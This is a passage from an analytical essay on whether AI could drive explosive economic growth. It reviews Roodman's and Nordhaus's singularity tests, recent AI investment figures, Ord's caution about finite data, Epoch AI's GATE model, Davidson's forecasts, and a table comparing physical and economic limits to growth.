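The steadiness of growth since 1980 is stronger evidence against Roodman's model than its slowness. The model includes random shocks, and at the 2019 level of gross world product, his estimates imply that growth in a single year has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. One year at 2.9% is therefore unremarkable, and growth over the whole period since 1980 is only about one standard deviation below what the model predicts. But annual growth over that period has had a standard deviation of about 1.2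 points, whereas the model implies 7 to 10.

If the gap is due to bad luck, growth should eventually catch up. If it comes from a neglected term, future growth depends on the form of that term. Suppose the term removes a share of growth that doubles whenever output doubles. To explain the 2019 figure, it must already remove 59% of growth, so growth would stop when GWP reached 1.7 times its 2019 level. This version matches average growth in each decade since 1980 to within half a percentage point. Alternatively, growth might level off, as in the earlier formula that divides the growth term by 1 + (y/y_c)^B. If that formula is fitted to the 2019 figure, growth would slowly rise to 4.9% a year and stay there. I would not treat either number as a forecast, since a single observation determines both.

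The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how far to trust a smooth model that does fit past data. Suppose historians' data are too poor to reveal a factor that removes less than 10% of growth. If that share doubles with each doubling of output, the factor could stop growth when output reaches only ten times its present level. If the share quadruples with each doubling, growth could stop at about 3.2 times the present level. A good fit to the past therefore justifies extrapolating to at most ten times present output, and less if the missing factor strengthens quickly. To go further, forecasters need direct evidence about particular factors, such as the radiation law that determines how much waste heat the earth can lose.

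### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, the economist who measured the price of light, looked for early signs of acceleration in American data. The model in Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs. If σ is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it improves. Once that share is close to 100%, growth is

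g = h + sY/K

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s the share of output that people invest and K the capital stock. Because better capital produces more output per unit, Y/K rises exponentially, and growth eventually passes any given rate. Output still stays finite on every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity. For his tests, Nordhaus counts growth of 20% a year as a singularity.

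In his example, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about an earlier draft, points out that growth accelerates in this example even though the rate of innovation never changes.

The timing depends heavily on σ. For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%, the effective amount of capital per worker has to increase about 7,800-fold if σ is 1.25, but only 36-fold if σ is 2. If it grows 13% a year, that takes 73 years when σ is 1.25 and 29 years when σ is 2.

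Nordhaus derived six tests from this model.

| Test | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates are close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
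| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Up, mainly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing are showing up in other industries | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

In the model, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. If that share keeps rising at its recent pace, this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implies that such fast growth is more than a century away. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise in capital's share.

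He separately tested consumer spending, using data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Growth would speed up if people spent a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, but that share fell slightly, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus concluded in a paper whose final version appeared in 2021 that a singularity is not near. His tests are good evidence that computers had not begun to accelerate growth by 2014. They are weaker evidence about machines that could replace workers in most jobs, because σ describes what firms can do with existing technology. In Hansen and Prescott's model of the industrial revolution, for example, the new technology does not affect the data until it is cheap enough to use.

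Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now builds on the six indicators. It follows several at once, so the result doesn't depend on any single one, and it applies fixed rules to judge how strong the evidence is. The lab cautions that even positive readings would be consistent with a takeoff but would not prove that one is coming.

### Recent growth and investment

By Nordhaus's second test, American productivity is still not clearly accelerating. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, estimates that productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025. That is just below the long-run average and far less than during the internet boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

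Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, which he took as a sign that AI was contributing a lot to productivity (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A gap between output and employment growth across the whole economy is weaker evidence, because output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

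AI has changed the investment figures most. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and that forecasters expect roughly double the 2025 amount in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They treat the spending as a clue to how large a productivity boom the firms expect.

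Firms' investment is useful evidence of what they expect, because they are risking their own money. But they can be wrong, and their spending raises GDP before the new equipment has produced anything. Jason Furman of Harvard University estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Much of the equipment came from abroad, and GDP excludes imports, so the net contribution was smaller.

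The investment boom cannot continue at this pace for long. Spending of $760 billion is about 2.4% of American GDP. Three more doublings would bring it to about a fifth of GDP, roughly as much as the whole country now invests. After that, spending could keep doubling only if the economy grew much faster or other countries paid for it.

### What a finite record can show

Even perfect data on AI progress could not prove that a singularity was coming. As Ord explains, whether y reaches infinity in finite time depends on how its growth changes across its whole range, and observers only see part of that range. Later progress can be fast enough to outweigh slow progress over one part, or slow enough to cancel out fast progress.

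One of his examples is an AI system whose capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows a curve close to exp(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, and never becomes infinite. A forecaster who assumed a power law would wrongly conclude that it would.

Researchers often measure the elasticity of ẏ, the percentage by which ẏ rises when y rises by 1%. In a power law, any elasticity above 1 leads to a singularity. But in the equation ẏ = y log(y), y never becomes infinite, even though the elasticity is 1.14 when y is 1,000 and 1.07 when y is a million. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to determine whether the elasticity is slowly falling towards 1, and current measures of AI capability are far too noisy for that.

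Ord still thinks an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Evidence about how the elasticity changes over time and how far generation times can fall could help more. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Genewein and colleagues similarly recommend tracking how much of AI research is automated.

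For most practical purposes, the next few doublings matter more than whether a model's growth curve eventually reaches infinity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. A change like that can show up fairly quickly in data on recent growth.

World growth has also fallen behind the acceleration that a hyperbolic trend predicts. Davidson notes that it first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. On a hyperbola, each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. The rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500 years, so the next should have taken about 50 and brought growth to 30% a year by the 1950s. The dates are rough, but a delay of 70 years fits Davidson's view that falling fertility weakened the old feedback loop.

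### GATE: several limits in one model

Most of the models so far isolate one or two influences on growth, but Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines several. In the model, people divide output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing power, and research on chips and software. More computing power for training lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, and more computing power for running AI lets it do more work on each task. The extra output can then go toward more consumption and investment.

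Several factors slow this loop. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks that still need people limit how much the others can add to output. New ideas get harder to find. Very rapid investment costs extra because suppliers cannot expand quickly. People also choose how much to invest by looking ahead, rather than investing a fixed share.

With *GATE*'s default settings, growth still becomes explosive, and investment in AI immediately jumps to far more than companies actually spend. The five technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025, only about 0.4% of the $100 trillion of world output with which the model starts. One reason is that investors in the model know what AI will be able to do, whereas real investors have to guess and may have trouble borrowing. Another possible reason is that the model leaves out real obstacles, such as the time it takes to build power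 stations. Either way, the model's predicted dates are less reliable than its account of how its parts affect one another.

One of the most important settings is the exponent μ (mu) on an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. The default is 0, which leaves this input out, but users can raise it to 0.3. The table shows the effect of raising μ once machines can do all the work. It assumes that technology does not improve, people invest a constant share of output, and growth starts at 30% a year.

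| Output multiplied by | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 23% | 11% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 14% | 1.6% |

Better technology could make up for the scarce input. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for hyperbolic growth, growth would accelerate if μ was below 0.32. But at 0.3, capital would have to increase about a million billion times before the growth rate doubled. Growth would then be indistinguishable in practice from an exponential, even though the model has a singularity.

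*GATE* may also understate scarcity when μ is above 0, because a Cobb–Douglas exponent cannot produce the ceiling on output that comes with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Its other starting values are uncertain too. For example, it estimates the world's capital stock at $450 trillion, to within about a factor of two, by dividing yearly investment of $27 trillion by a 6% depreciation rate. That uncertainty matters less than the choice of μ, because a different starting stock mainly changes when growth would accelerate, while μ affects how long fast growth can last.

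### How likely is explosive growth?

Davidson's 2021 report asked whether economics gives us good reason to rule out growth above 30% a year by 2100, a broader question than the one *GATE* addresses. He compared two ways of extrapolating. Income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, which suggests that growth will stay near its present rate, but GWP growth has accelerated over 10,000 years and may do so again if that trend holds. He gives more weight to the first trend for the near future, because its data are recent and reliable, and increasing weight to the second for later dates.

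He concluded that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also highly plausible. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate, so if population growth slows and machines do not replace researchers, income growth should slow too.

One objection he considered was that no part of the economy was growing explosively. Investment in AI has since grown that fast, by about 35% a year between 2022 and 2025. But this is spending on inputs, and small sectors have often grown this fast before slowing down.

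In the largest survey of economists Davidson could find, the average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all the economists thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Davidson doubts that this is strong evidence against explosive growth. The economists saw growth data only for the twentieth century, and the questions did not mention advanced AI or cover outcomes with a probability below 10%. On average, the economists rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

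People who study advanced AI give much higher probabilities. Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, put the chance of AI that could drive growth of 20% to 30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds for this century, and Trammell sees about a 50% chance that measured growth will peak above ten times today's rate. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

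These forecasts differ mainly in how much work they assume machines will do. Acemoglu considered the tasks that AI could profitably take over within a decade, based on the systems of the time. Trammell and Korinek describe dramatic growth when machines can do all the work of production. I think the second assumption is the better guide to the long run, because AI has already taken over many tasks that it could not do in 2024. The first may be more accurate for the next few years, because machines that can do a job in principle still need factories, power and customers before they affect GWP.

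### Comparing the limits

Ord separates limits by the shape of growth they produce. A ceiling on the economy's size makes growth level off, a maximum yearly increase makes it linear, and a maximum percentage rate makes it exponential. A ceiling also limits how long fast growth can last. An economy that can become at most a hundred times larger can grow by 30% a year for about 18 years.

| Candidate limit | What it caps | Roughly where it binds | How well we know this |
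|---|---|---|---|
| Finite steps | Neither; only rules out infinity on a fixed date, if steps have a minimum length | Never stops growth by itself | Certain, as mathematics |
| Delays in building and research | Rate | A three-year delay cuts growth of 30% to 18%, and 300% to 50% | Well for today's factories, poorly for AI research |
| Smaller families | Rate, by breaking the link between output and labour | Population growth peaked around 1970, below 4 billion people | Well; machine workers could restore the link |
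| New kinds of technology | Neither; can raise or lower both | Unknown | Very poorly |
| Tasks that only people can do | Level, unless people keep getting better at them | With σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, 10 to 100 times today's output | Poorly; depends on σ and on what machines can learn |
| Computing power for experiments | Rate of AI progress | Unknown | Poorly; estimates of σ disagree |
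| Copying of industry | Rate | Output doubles every one to two years with today's technology | Moderately; assumes full automation |
| Minerals | Level, unless substitutes exist | Copper becomes much harder to mine at about ten times today's economy | Moderately |
| Waste heat | Level of energy use on earth | 84 times today's use for 1°C of warming, 520 times for 6°C | Well |
| Sunlight reaching the earth | Level of energy use | About 6,000 times today's use | Very well |
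| Speed of light | Rate, for an economy spreading through space | 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years, without better use of resources | Very well |
| Satiation and caution | Rate | Depends on how quickly extra money loses value | Poorly |
| Regulation and conflict | Either | Could delay growth by years, perhaps decades | Poorly |
| Shifts in spending towards scarce goods | Measured rate | Possibly before growth is ten times today's rate | Very poorly |
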